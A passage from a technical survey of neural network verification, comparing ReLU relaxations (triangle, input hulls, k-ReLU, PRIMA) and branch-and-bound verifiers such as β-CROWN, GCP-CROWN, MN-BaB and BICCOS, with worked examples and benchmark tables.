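No solver could list so many inequalities, but it doesn't have to. It can solve the linear program with a few of them, look at the solution, and add only the inequalities that this solution violates. The tightest upper inequality at a given point x is easy to find:

1. For each input, compute its relative position (xᵢ − pᵢ)/(qᵢ − pᵢ), which lies between 0 and 1.
2. Starting with I empty, add inputs to I in increasing order of this position, as long as ℓ(I) stays at zero or above.
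3. Take h to be the first input that would make ℓ(I) negative.

If z satisfies the resulting inequality, it satisfies all the others at that point too. Sorting the inputs takes time proportional to d log d, and a method based on weighted medians reduces this to d. Because this search is fast, the ellipsoid algorithm can solve the full linear program in polynomial time, despite its exponential number of constraints. The implementation by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues uses the simplex method, which does not guarantee polynomial time but was faster in practice.

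### The maximum of two inputs

For ρ(x − y) on the unit square, the pre-activation is lowest at x = 0, y = 1. The values of ℓ are 1 for the empty set, 0 for {x}, 0 for {y} and −1 for both inputs together. Two choices of I and h meet the conditions:

- I = {x} and h = y give z ≤ x.
- I = {y} and h = x give z ≤ 1 − y.

The second inequality gives y + z ≤ 1, which lowers the upper bound on y + ρ(x − y) from 1.5 under the triangle relaxation to 1, the true maximum. The lower bound was already exact.

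The bounds are also exact on every other box. The relaxation is the convex hull of the points (x, y, ρ(x − y)) over the box, and the output y + z is linear in x, y and z, so its minimum and maximum over the hull are values the network attains. For example, if x ranges over [0, 2] and y over [0, 1], the inequality with I = {y} becomes z ≤ 1 − y + x/2. Then y + z ≤ 1 + x/2 ≤ 2, which is the true maximum, whereas the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 7/3.

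### How much the hull gains

Anderson and colleagues show that the hull's advantage over the triangle can grow with the number of inputs. Their example is ρ(x₁ + … + x_d) with d even and every input between −γ and γ. At the point (γ, −γ, γ, −γ, …) the pre-activation is 0. The triangle uses only the pre-activation and its interval, [−γd, γd], so it allows any output from 0 up to γd/2. But the point is a corner of the input box, so the hull allows only the true output, 0. The maximum of two inputs is the case d = 2 with γ = ½, after a change of coordinates.

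The gap of γd/2 grows without limit, although it is always half of the neuron's largest output, γd. The example also covers only one neuron at one point, so it doesn't show how much the bounds of a whole network improve.

For a neuron with only one input, the hull is the triangle and there is no gain. The method still relaxes the two neurons in the network ρ(x) − ρ(x) independently, so the computed range stays [−½, ½].

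### What the box leaves out

The hull can also lose precision in deeper layers, because a box does not record how a neuron's inputs depend on each other. Suppose a network computes the maximum of x, y and a third input t, all between 0 and 1, by applying the same construction twice:

t + ρ(y + z − t), with z = ρ(x − y).

The second ReLU has the inputs y, z and t. The first one guarantees y + z ≤ 1, but the box lets y and z both equal 1. The hull over this box gives three upper inequalities for the second output z′:

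z′ ≤ y + z, z′ ≤ y + 1 − t and z′ ≤ z + 1 − t.

At x = t = 1 and y = z = ½, these allow z′ = ½, so the upper bound for the network is 1.5 instead of 1. Adding a ReLU around y + z fixes this. Since y + z is never negative, the ReLU doesn't change its value, but it turns the sum into a single input with its own interval. If the intervals are computed by linear programming, the second step then works like the first, and the bounds are exact on every box inside the unit cube.

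De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* that the hull can give looser bounds than the triangle if the verifier leaves out separately computed pre-activation bounds. In the network above, for example, a linear program finds that y + z − t lies in [−1, 1], while the box alone gives [−1, 2]. At y = z = t = ½, the hull over the box allows z′ = 1, but the triangle on [−1, 1] allows only ¾. Neither region contains the other, so De Palma and colleagues keep both sets of constraints. The linear program of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also keeps both, since it starts with the triangle and adds inequalities.

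### Single-neuron or multi-neuron

De Palma and colleagues follow Tjandraatmadja and colleagues in calling the relaxation single-neuron, whereas Baader and colleagues list it among the multi-neuron relaxations. The choice of definition decides whether it is true that single-neuron relaxations cannot express the maximum of two inputs:

| Definition of a single-neuron constraint | Does it include the hull over the inputs? | "No single-neuron relaxation can express the maximum" |
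|---|---|---|
| It links one neuron's output to that neuron's own pre-activation | No | True |
| It contains the output of only one ReLU | Yes | False, because y + ρ(x − y) has exact bounds on every box |

There is no contradiction between the two groups' results, because the impossibility proof does not cover constraints such as z ≤ 1 − y.

Mao and colleagues also use the narrower definition, and define a relaxation, M₁, that is close to the hull over the inputs. In each ReLU layer, M₁ takes the convex hull of one neuron's output together with all of the layer's pre-activations, and uses the triangle relaxation for the remaining neurons. In the running example, the pre-activations are a = x − y and b = y, and M₁ produces c ≤ a + b and c ≤ 1 − b for the output c. Substituting for a and b gives the earlier inequalities z ≤ x and z ≤ 1 − y.

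M₁ takes the hull over a polytope, whose constraints can include y + z ≤ 1, while the method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues takes it over a box. Mao and colleagues use this difference to prove by induction that M₁ gives exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs on the unit cube, without the extra ReLUs that the box version needs. However, M₁ takes the hull for only one neuron per layer, while the method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues can take it for all of them.

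### Two verification algorithms

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers from these inequalities. OptC2V starts with the triangle linear program, solves it, and adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron. It does this three times for every bound it computes.

FastC2V avoids linear programming and extends DeepPoly instead. On y + ρ(x − y), it would work as follows:

1. Backward substitution with the triangle's upper line gives the bound 1.5, reached at x = y = 1.
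2. A forward pass through the same lines recovers the neuron's relaxed output at that input, z = ½.
3. The search finds that this point violates z ≤ 1 − y, which replaces the triangle's upper line.
4. A second backward substitution gives y + (1 − y) = 1.

The improvement is often smaller. In the paper's worked example, a network with two inputs and four ReLUs, the bound drops from 4 to about 3.83, while the true maximum is 3. A new inequality can also be looser than the old one in other parts of the box, so FastC2V keeps the better of the two bounds. Repeating the procedure more than once gave no further improvement in the experiments.

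The main experiment measured how many test images each method could verify on seven public networks. The numbers in brackets are average seconds per image. RefineZono combines mixed-integer programming, linear programming and DeepPoly. kPoly constrains several neurons in a layer jointly. The last column is the upper limit set by a gradient attack.

| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | RefineZono | kPoly | Limit |
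|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100, ε = 0.026 | 160 (0.7) | 279 (8.7) | 201 (50.5) | 429 (136.7) | 312 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST 9x100, ε = 0.026 | 182 (1.4) | 269 (19.3) | 223 (385.6) | 384 (759.4) | 304 | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST 6x200, ε = 0.015 | 292 (2.4) | 477 (25.2) | 344 (218.2) | 601 (402.8) | 341 | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST 9x200, ε = 0.015 | 259 (5.6) | 392 (57.2) | 307 (2,824.7) | 528 (3,450.7) | 316 | 506 | 911 |
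| MNIST ConvSmall, ε = 0.12 | 162 (0.9) | 274 (5.3) | 242 (23.1) | 436 (55.4) | 179 | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST ConvBig, ε = 0.3 | 652 (7.4) | 691 (16.3) | 743 (24.9) | 771 (102.0) | 648 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, ε = 2/255 | 359 (2.8) | 390 (15.3) | 373 (38.1) | 398 (104.8) | 347 | 399 | 482 |

OptC2V verified more images than the triangle linear program on every network, and closed between 23% and 46% of the gap between that program and the attack limit. The paper reports that it took 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as the triangle program, but the table shows a factor of about 4 on ConvBig. FastC2V verified more images than the triangle program on six of the seven networks and took less time on all seven. It keeps only one upper and one lower inequality per neuron, so a single well-chosen upper inequality usually helped more than solving exactly with the triangle's three inequalities.

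OptC2V did better than kPoly on five networks and slightly worse on the other two. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues took the figures for kPoly and RefineZono from an earlier paper, which reports average times of 40 seconds to 8 minutes for kPoly and 4 to 15 minutes for RefineZono, so speeds cannot be compared reliably. For the linear programming results on the three convolutional networks, they set weights below 10⁻⁵ to zero to keep the solver stable, so those results are for slightly different networks from the ones trained.

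### Faster solvers and current use

OptC2V needed nearly an hour per image on the 9x200 network. To solve the relaxation faster, De Palma and colleagues developed dual methods that run on graphics processors. A dual method needs one multiplier for each constraint, and this relaxation has exponentially many. Their two solvers handle this in different ways.

Active Set starts with the multipliers for the triangle's constraints and improves them by gradient steps. Periodically, it runs the linear-time search and adds a multiplier for each neuron's most violated inequality. All other multipliers stay at zero. The verifier can stop at any point with a valid bound, but memory use grows with each added multiplier. Saddle Point uses a variant of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm that changes only a few multipliers per step. Its memory use grows only linearly with network size, but it restricts the range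 of the multipliers, which can loosen the bound.

De Palma and colleagues report better bounds than off-the-shelf solvers in a tenth of the time or less. No dual bound can be tighter than the bound from the full relaxation, so the off-the-shelf solvers must have stopped before adding all the useful inequalities. De Palma and colleagues also use their solvers inside branch and bound, where a rule switches from a fast, loose method to a tighter one on harder subproblems. They report large speed-ups in complete verification.

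The hull over the inputs has nevertheless not become the standard choice. In their overview of complete verifiers, Mao and colleagues group the work of Anderson and Tjandraatmadja with mixed-integer methods and name other branch-and-bound verifiers as the state of the art. Under their narrower definition of single-neuron relaxations, however, the verifier of De Palma and colleagues is an exception to their statement that all existing branch-and-bound verifiers use such relaxations.

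## Relaxing several neurons of a layer together

The hull over one neuron's inputs gives exact bounds for y + ρ(x − y), but it leaves the range of ρ(x) − ρ(x) at [−½, ½] because it relaxes the two neurons independently. To get the exact range, a verifier needs a constraint that contains both neurons' outputs. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir et al., 2019) introduced k-ReLU, which jointly relaxes groups of k neurons from the same layer. With k = 1, it is the triangle relaxation.

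### The joint hull of a group

For each group, the verifier takes four steps:

1. Bound the group's pre-activations by a polytope P, which can record relations between them as well as their separate intervals.
2. Cut P by the signs of the pre-activations, which gives up to 2^k parts.
3. Apply the ReLUs within each part, where they are all linear.
4. Take the convex hull of all the parts together.

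The hull has 2k dimensions, one for each pre-activation and one for each output. The verifier adds the hull's inequalities to the linear program for the whole network.

In ρ(x) − ρ(x), let a and b be the two pre-activations and c and d the outputs. Both pre-activations equal x, so P is a line segment on which a = b. Cutting it by sign gives the following parts:

- Where a and b are at least 0, c = a and d = b, so c = d.
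- Where a and b are at most 0, c = d = 0.
- Where the signs are opposite, a = b leaves only the point a = b = 0, and again c = d = 0.

The two outputs, c and d, are equal in every part. The hull adds only averages of points from these parts, so c = d throughout the hull and the computed range of c − d is exactly 0. The hull still contains points that are not on the graph, such as c = d = ½ at x = 0, but the errors in c and d cancel in c − d.

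In Singh and colleagues' worked example, the two neurons are less closely related. The inputs x and y range over [−1, 1], the pre-activations are a = x + y and b = x − y, and the network outputs c + 2d, where c = ReLU(a) and d = ReLU(b). At x = 1 and y = −1, a is 0 and b is 2. The triangle relaxation of the first neuron allows c = 1 there, so the upper bound is 1 + 2·2 = 5, while the true maximum is 4.

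Each pre-activation ranges over [−2, 2], but the two cannot be large at the same time, because |x + y| + |x − y| is at most 2. The polytope P is therefore a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Since 2ρ(v) − v = |v|, every point on the graph satisfies

2c + 2d − a − b = |a| + |b| ≤ 2.

The left side is linear in the four variables, so the hull satisfies this inequality too. At a = 0 and b = 2 it forces c = 0, and the upper bound for the network drops to 4. This inequality and the four lower ones (c ≥ 0, c ≥ a, d ≥ 0 and d ≥ b) define the complete joint hull. The two triangles have six inequalities instead of five, but their upper lines both follow from the joint inequality.

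The gain depends on the relation between a and b. If P were the whole square [−2, 2]², the joint hull would be no tighter than the two triangles. Singh and colleagues prove that the joint relaxation is strictly smaller whenever at least one group's polytope is strictly smaller than its box. But a smaller region may not give a tighter output range, because the excluded points may not be the ones that determine the range.

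### Finding the relations

The best choice of P would be the projection of all the verifier's constraints on the layer onto the group's pre-activations, but this projection takes too much computation. Singh and colleagues instead bound every sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k in which each coefficient is −1, 0 or 1 and at least one is nonzero. This gives 3^k − 1 inequalities, which is 8 for two neurons, 26 for three and 242 for five. Their verifier, kPoly, computes each bound by backward substitution with DeepPoly. In both examples above, these inequalities describe P exactly.

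Inequalities of the permitted form can miss a relation that has other coefficients. The network ρ(x) − ½ρ(2x) also outputs 0 everywhere, but its pre-activations satisfy b = 2a. On [−1, 1], the best permitted inequalities are |a| ≤ 1, |b| ≤ 2, |b − a| ≤ 1 and |a + b| ≤ 3, which describe a parallelogram instead of a line segment. The parallelogram includes the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the neurons' outputs (c, d) are (1, 0) and (0, 0). Averaging the two cases gives a = b = 0, c = ½ and d = 0. This is consistent with x = 0, and the network's output is then ½. The computed range is [−¼, ½], only slightly better than the triangle's [−½, ½], although the joint hull over the exact P would still give 0.

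The verifier also has to choose which neurons to group. kPoly divides a layer into separate groups and puts the neurons with the largest triangles together, on the reasoning that they have the most precision to recover. For k above 3, it replaces the hull of the whole group with the hulls of smaller subsets, so a group of five contributes the constraints from its ten subsets of three.

### A single unstable neuron

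Relaxing neurons together does not tighten the bound for the network y + ρ(x − y), although it does for ρ(x) − ρ(x). On the unit square, the only unstable neuron is the one with pre-activation x − y. Mao and colleagues define k-ReLU with groups that contain only unstable neurons, so this neuron has no others to be grouped with. The relaxation is therefore the triangle for every k, and the upper bound is 1.5.

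The loss occurs because the group omits the stable neuron, whose pre-activation is b = y. If the group included it, P would include the constraint a + b ≤ 1 and the hull would satisfy c ≤ 1 − b, the same inequality that gives M₁ the exact upper bound of 1.

Rewriting the network with more unstable neurons does not make k-ReLU exact on every box. The argument against the triangle relaxation used a small box on which every unstable neuron depends on x − y alone. Moving the input along the diagonal does not change these neurons' pre-activations or outputs, so it cannot violate a joint constraint on them either. The false maximum therefore remains for every k, as long as the groups contain only unstable neurons.

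### Making the hulls affordable

For a polytope with n corners in D dimensions, the best exact hull algorithms take time of order n·log n + n^⌊D/2⌋. A group of k neurons has D = 2k, so the exponent is k. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) report in *PRIMA* that computing the exact hull takes several minutes for a single group of four ReLUs. Their verifier, also called PRIMA, approximates the hull from outside in less than 50 milliseconds.

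Part of the saving comes from working in fewer dimensions. PRIMA merges the 2^k parts in pairs and introduces one output at a time. For the diamond, it starts with the half where a ≤ 0, which has one part with b ≤ 0 and one with b ≥ 0. It adds the output d to both parts and merges them in the three dimensions a, b and d. After doing the same for the half where a ≥ 0, it adds c and merges the halves in four dimensions. A group of three neurons takes seven merges, and only the last is in six dimensions.

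PRIMA also approximates each merge. A polytope can be described by its corners or its inequalities. Pooling the corners of two polytopes is enough to describe their hull, but the linear program requires inequalities. The standard conversion uses duality, which swaps the roles of corners and inequalities, to turn the hull problem into an intersection problem. It then adds one polytope's inequalities to the other, one at a time. The number of new corners created by each addition can grow with the square of the existing number, so the total can grow exponentially.

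PRIMA adds all the inequalities in one step. It draws a line from each corner that satisfies them to each corner that violates at least one, and keeps the first point where the line meets the boundary of a new inequality. This takes polynomial time but can miss corners of the intersection. A missing corner makes the dual polytope too small. Duality reverses inclusion, so the approximate hull in the original space always contains the exact one, and the bounds stay sound. PRIMA runs the step in both directions and combines the results, which makes it exact in up to three dimensions.

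On a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, Müller and colleagues found that their method was on average 200 times faster than computing the exact convex hull for groups of three neurons. It also produced fewer constraints and lost very little precision.

WraLU (2024) avoids converting between corners and inequalities by building the outer region directly. It uses the linear pieces of the ReLUs as lower faces, as the triangle relaxation does, and constructs upper faces that adjoin them. WraAct (2025) extends this approach to other activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh.

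### Many small groups

The time saved could allow larger groups or more of them. Müller and colleagues found that many small groups worked best, and used groups of three in all their experiments.

The groups in PRIMA can overlap. In kPoly, each neuron belongs to one group, so a layer of 100 unstable neurons has at most 33 groups of three, and the constraints ignore the relations between most pairs of neurons. Such a layer has 161,700 possible groups of three, which is too many to use. PRIMA divides the layer into sets, usually of 50 or 100 neurons in the ReLU experiments, and picks groups within each set, any two of which share at most a chosen number of neurons. If two groups can share only one neuron, each pair of neurons appears in at most one group, which limits a set of 100 to 1,650 groups. Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA uses up to two orders of magnitude more groups than earlier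 methods.

### Images certified

Singh and colleagues first measured the effect of k on the ten outputs of an MNIST classifier with 200 neurons per layer. They computed an interval for each output and multiplied the widths to get the volume of a ten-dimensional box. The volume was 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with k = 1, 5.1 × 10⁷ with k = 2 and 3.0 × 10⁵ with k = 3. It fell by nine orders of magnitude from k = 1 to k = 3, but because the box has ten dimensions, the intervals became about eight times narrower on average.

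The most direct test of kPoly's joint constraints used 100 images and a small convolutional MNIST network. kPoly certified 20 images when it relaxed neurons one at a time (k = 1) and 35 when it relaxed them in larger groups. With random groups it certified 34, so in this test the choice of groups mattered much less than using joint constraints at all. With k = 1, verification took 9 seconds per image, while kPoly averaged 477 seconds on the full image set for this network.

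The next table compares kPoly and PRIMA with DeepPoly on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, excluding those the network misclassifies. Seconds per image are in brackets, and the last column gives Müller and colleagues' upper limit on the number of images any method could certify. The first four networks are the previous section's 6x100, 9x100, 6x200 and 9x200, which Müller and colleagues renamed because they have five or eight hidden layers rather than six or nine.

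| Network | ε | DeepPoly | kPoly | PRIMA | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5x100 | 0.026 | 160 (0.3) | 441 (307) | 510 (159) | 842 |
| MNIST 8x100 | 0.026 | 182 (0.4) | 369 (171) | 428 (301) | 820 |
| MNIST 5x200 | 0.015 | 292 (0.5) | 574 (187) | 690 (224) | 901 |
| MNIST 8x200 | 0.015 | 259 (0.9) | 506 (464) | 624 (395) | 911 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 711 (21) | 736 (40) | 775 (11) | 804 |
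| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 359 (4) | 399 (86) | 446 (13) | 482 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 2/255 | 421 (43) | 459 (346) | 483 (176) | 613 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 8/255 | 243 (12) | 245 (91) | 249 (64) | 290 |

On the first four networks, which were trained normally, PRIMA certified 2.3 to 3.2 times as many images as DeepPoly, and about twice as many as the triangle linear program in the previous section, or slightly more. The gains were smaller on the other four networks, whose training already made them easier to certify. On the ResNet, DeepPoly came within six images of PRIMA.

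Joint constraints account for only part of the gain over DeepPoly. On the first four networks, kPoly and PRIMA both also used linear programs to tighten the neurons' intervals and a mixed-integer encoding for the second ReLU layer, so the comparison between the two is fairer there. On the convolutional networks, PRIMA used a mixed-integer encoding for some neurons in the last layers, which may explain some of its lead over kPoly.

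The running times are less comparable. The kPoly times match those in Singh and colleagues' paper, which were measured on different machines, and PRIMA used a graphics processor for the convolutional networks. PRIMA was still slower than kPoly on two of the eight networks. Solving the linear program, which PRIMA does on an ordinary processor, had become the main bottleneck.

Müller and colleagues also compared PRIMA with β-CROWN, which uses single-neuron bounds and case splitting. For one network, PRIMA certified 57 of 100 CIFAR-10 images and β-CROWN certified 43, and PRIMA took less than half the time. For another network, PRIMA certified 43 and β-CROWN 46 in similar times.

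The approach also works for activations other than the ReLU. On eight MNIST networks with tanh or sigmoid activations, PRIMA certified 14 to 34 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly. It took half a minute to six minutes per image, while DeepPoly took a second or less. On a network with over 100,000 neurons that predicts a car's steering angle, PRIMA reduced the average width of the certified range of angles from 19.6° to 16.5° at ε = 2/255.

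### Joint constraints for only a few neurons

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* reduces the computation by jointly relaxing only two or three neurons, all from one layer, and using DeepPoly's bounds for the rest. It selects these neurons by adapting a branching heuristic, a rule for deciding which neuron a verifier should split into cases. Such heuristics are designed to pick neurons whose single-neuron bounds are too loose, and a joint constraint is likely to help with the same neurons.

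For each unstable neuron, the method bounds the network's output separately for each linear piece of the activation function. It combines these bounds and scores the neuron by the average distance between the lower and upper bounds. It then picks the layer with the highest total score and, within that layer, the highest-scoring neurons.

The method does not compute a hull. It fixes the coefficients of each joint inequality in advance and searches only for the constant. For neurons with pre-activations vᵢ and outputs zᵢ, the inequalities have the form

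Σ εᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢvᵢ) ≤ t,

where each εᵢ is −1, 0 or 1, at least two of them are non-zero, and sᵢ is the slope of one of neuron i's linear bounds. There are 4 choices of signs for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, and the method uses each choice once with the lower slopes and once with the upper ones. For ρ(x) − ρ(x), one of these inequalities is c − d ≤ t, and the best constant is t = 0.

To find t, the method splits the selected neurons into cases, as k-ReLU does, and computes a valid constant for each case with a dual method. The largest of these constants is valid for every case. The method then uses the new inequalities in linear programs to tighten the intervals of neurons throughout the network. The whole procedure can run up to ten times.

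The experiments used Marabou, a complete verifier that splits a problem into cases and normally computes its bounds with DeepPoly. The new method replaced DeepPoly only for the initial bounds, before any splitting. The experiments covered 344 robustness queries on six MNIST networks, with a time limit of 235 minutes per query. A query counted as solved if Marabou proved robustness or found a violation.

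| Method for the initial bounds | Queries solved | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints for selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

Marabou solved 49% more queries with the partial method than with DeepPoly, and took 17% less time on average. Each average covers only the queries solved with that method, so the 17% is not a speed-up on a common set of problems. DeepPoly was faster on many easy queries because the extra constraints were unnecessary.

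Of the 99 additional queries solved, 65 were on one network with eight hidden layers, where the total rose from 33 to 98. None of the six networks uses ReLUs alone. Four, including the eight-layer one, use the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero.

In ablation tests, the same kind of linear programming pass with only single-neuron constraints solved 194 queries, fewer than DeepPoly, so the improvement required the joint constraints. With the layer and neurons chosen at random, the method solved 273, so most of the gain over DeepPoly did not depend on the selection rule, although the rule doubled or nearly tripled the number of queries solved on two of the networks. When the procedure ran once instead of up to ten times, the method solved 298 queries and the average time fell to 451 seconds.

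The version with joint constraints for nearly all neurons applies the same procedure to groups of consecutive unstable neurons in every layer. Its poor result shows how much computation this procedure takes, but not how PRIMA or kPoly would have performed, since the experiments included neither. The tighter bounds were worth the extra time on one network with ReLU, multiplication and softmax operations, where the full version solved all 36 queries, compared with 29 for the partial method and 10 for DeepPoly.

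## Constraints across layers and branch and bound

kPoly and PRIMA tighten a relaxation of the whole input set, but if the bound is still too loose, the property stays undecided. Branch and bound can go on from there, and since 2022 several verifiers have combined it with joint constraints, including constraints that link neurons in different layers.

### Splitting on unstable neurons

To prove that an output stays below a threshold, the verifier bounds the output over the whole input set. If the bound is too loose, the verifier picks an unstable neuron with pre-activation v and splits the problem into two subproblems, one with v ≥ 0 and one with v ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in both, so it no longer causes relaxation error. The verifier drops every subproblem whose bound proves the requirement and splits the others again. The proof is complete when no subproblems remain.

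For y + ρ(x − y) on the unit square, one split on the sign of x − y is enough to make the upper bound exact. The output is x where x − y ≥ 0 and y where x − y ≤ 0. Both are at most 1, so the bound falls from 1.5 to 1.

Larger networks may need many splits. According to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, scalability therefore depends on the rule for choosing the next neuron. A widely used rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, tries each with bound propagation, and keeps the one that helps most. Davis and colleagues (2026) show that FSB is a special case of lookahead, in which the verifier tries splits before committing to one. Lookahead also produces extra lemmas, facts that the verifier can reuse later, and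 it made both Marabou and α,β-CROWN consistently faster.

### Split constraints in β-CROWN

Fast methods such as CROWN make a split neuron linear but ignore the condition v ≥ 0 or v ≤ 0 that came with the split, which can make the search incomplete. For example, ρ(x) − ρ(x) on [−1, 1] has a subproblem where the first neuron is on and the second is off. The output there is x, and the conditions x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 leave only x = 0. Without these conditions, backward substitution returns the whole interval [−1, 1]. Since there is no neuron left to split, the verifier can never prove that the output is below ½. Xu and colleagues pointed out that earlier work had usually assumed completeness, although it can fail even when a sound method bounds every subproblem.

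A linear program can include the split conditions as extra inequalities, but solving one for each subproblem is slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, instead give each split neuron a multiplier β ≥ 0. When the verifier computes a lower bound, it subtracts βv from the function it is minimising if the split condition is v ≥ 0, and adds βv if the condition is v ≤ 0. Neither change raises the function's value where the condition holds, so the bound stays sound.

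In the example, the lower bound becomes the minimum of x − βx over [−1, 1], which is 0 when β = 1. The upper bound follows in the same way from x ≤ 0, so the computed range is exactly 0.

In backward substitution, the multiplier only changes the coefficient of the split neuron's pre-activation. The verifier still runs the calculation on a graphics processor for many subproblems at once, and it improves β and the slopes α together by gradient steps. As with α-CROWN, the best values give the same bound as the linear program, which here includes the split conditions. The bound can be tighter if the verifier also optimises the hidden neurons' intervals. β-CROWN can also detect many subproblems with contradictory split conditions, because no input satisfies them and the lower bound can rise without limit.

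Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN is up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs. A search that stops early still gives a sound bound, the worst one among the subproblems it has reached. When stopped early, β-CROWN verified more images than the semidefinite verifier SDP-FO in about a thousandth of the time.

### General cuts in GCP-CROWN

Each split condition in β-CROWN involves only one neuron, so the relaxation of every subproblem is still single-neuron. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports hard instances on which the leading verifiers timed out but a general mixed-integer solver finished fairly quickly, sometimes without any branching. The paper attributes the solver's success to cutting planes, or cuts, which are inequalities that every exact solution satisfies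 but some points of the relaxation violate.

GCP-CROWN can use any linear inequality in the pre-activations, outputs and on/off variables δ of ReLUs in any layers. For example, δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 means that two neurons are never both on, even if they are several layers apart. PRIMA's constraints each involve neurons in only one layer and contain no on/off variables.

Each cut gets its own multiplier, as a split does. In the running example, c = ρ(x − y) and d = y satisfy c + d ≤ 1. To bound c + d from above, the verifier can add β(1 − c − d), which is never negative on the true graph:

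c + d ≤ (1 − β)(c + d) + β.

Backward substitution bounds c + d on the right by 1.5, so the resulting bound is 1.5 − β/2 for β between 0 and 1. At β = 1 the bound is exact, and the verifier obtains it without splitting any neurons.

The cuts come from an ordinary mixed-integer solver with its branching turned off. The solver generates cuts on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU, so the two don't compete for hardware. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every instance of the oval20 benchmark, averaging under 5 seconds each. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool in the 2021 competition. The method's main limitation is the mixed-integer solver, which has to process an encoding of the whole network and scales poorly.

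### PRIMA's constraints in MN-BaB

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari et al., 2022) presents MN-BaB, a verifier that takes its joint constraints from PRIMA. A constraint that holds on the whole input set also holds in every subproblem, so the verifier can reuse it throughout the search. The constraints enter the bound through multipliers, which the verifier optimises on a GPU. MN-BaB is complete because, once it has split every neuron, the network is linear and the best multipliers for the split conditions give exact bounds.

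The next table shows the share of the first 1,000 MNIST test images that each verifier certified, with average seconds per image in brackets. ERAN is the toolkit that includes DeepPoly and PRIMA. The MN-BaB results use the better of two branching rules.

| Network | ε | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | 0.12 | 73.2% (38) | 71.6% (46) | 71.0% (21) | 73.2% |
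| ConvBig | 0.30 | 78.6% (6) | 77.7% (78) | 78.3% (21) | 78.6% |
| ConvSuper | 0.18 | 0.5% (142) | – | 19.2% (86) | 37.3% |

On the first two networks, ERAN already reached the upper limit, and the joint constraints made little difference to the number of images certified. On ConvSuper, MN-BaB certified far more images than ERAN. There is no β-CROWN result for this network, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of PRIMA's constraints from that of fast case splitting. The β-CROWN figures come from Wang and colleagues' own paper, which makes the times harder to compare.

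### Cuts from finished subproblems in BICCOS

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) describes BICCOS, an algorithm that turns information from the branch-and-bound search into cuts without an external solver. These cuts contain only on/off variables, which may belong to neurons in any combination of layers.

Suppose the verifier has proved the requirement for the subproblem where neurons 1 and 3 are on and neuron 5 is off. Any remaining counterexample must differ from this pattern in at least one of the three neurons, so it satisfies

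δ₁ + δ₃ − δ₅ ≤ 1.

Unlike PRIMA's constraints, this cut removes real inputs, so it does not describe the network's graph. Removing them is safe because the verifier has already proved the requirement for them. The cut helps to find or rule out counterexamples.

In this form the cut doesn't help the search that produced it, because every other subproblem in the tree already differs from the pattern in at least one neuron. It becomes useful if the proof still works with fewer neurons fixed. If the proof doesn't need neuron 1, the cut becomes δ₃ − δ₅ ≤ 0, which also excludes cases in the branch where neuron 1 is off. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten its cuts, which takes some extra bounding. It also explores several search trees, since a pattern from one tree can rule out cases in another. Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS solved benchmarks that were too large for earlier methods with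 cuts.

### Removing inputs with Clip-and-Verify

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints on the network's inputs to shrink the region that a subproblem must cover. Many of these constraints are by-products of bound propagation, which already expresses its bounds as linear functions of the input.

In the running example, suppose the requirement is that y + ρ(x − y) ≤ 1.2 on the unit square. Backward substitution gives the upper bound (x + y + 1)/2, which proves the requirement wherever x + y ≤ 1.4. In the remaining region, x and y must both exceed 0.4 because neither can exceed 1. On the smaller box [0.4, 1]², x − y lies in [−0.6, 0.6], so the upper bound tightens to (x + y + 0.6)/2, which is at most 1.3. This proves the requirement except where x + y > 1.8, so both inputs must exceed 0.8. On [0.8, 1]², the upper bound is at most 1.1, which completes the proof without a split.

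This version is called relaxed clipping. A second version, complete clipping, uses the constraints directly to tighten the interval of each hidden neuron. It takes more computation but keeps information that relaxed clipping loses by enclosing the remaining region in a box. Both versions run on a graphics processor and need no external solver.

### Tighter bounds or more subproblems

A tighter bound reduces total time only if it cuts the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it raises the time per subproblem. Clip-and-Verify's results include an example where this happens and one where it doesn't. The figures below come from two pages on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, titled *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP* and *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*. The last column is the total time divided by the number of subproblems. Within each benchmark,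 all three methods verified the same number of properties.

| Benchmark | Method | Subproblems | Total time | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | α,β-CROWN | 142.3 million | 115 s | 0.8 µs |
| lsnc | Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million | 99 s | 1.1 µs |
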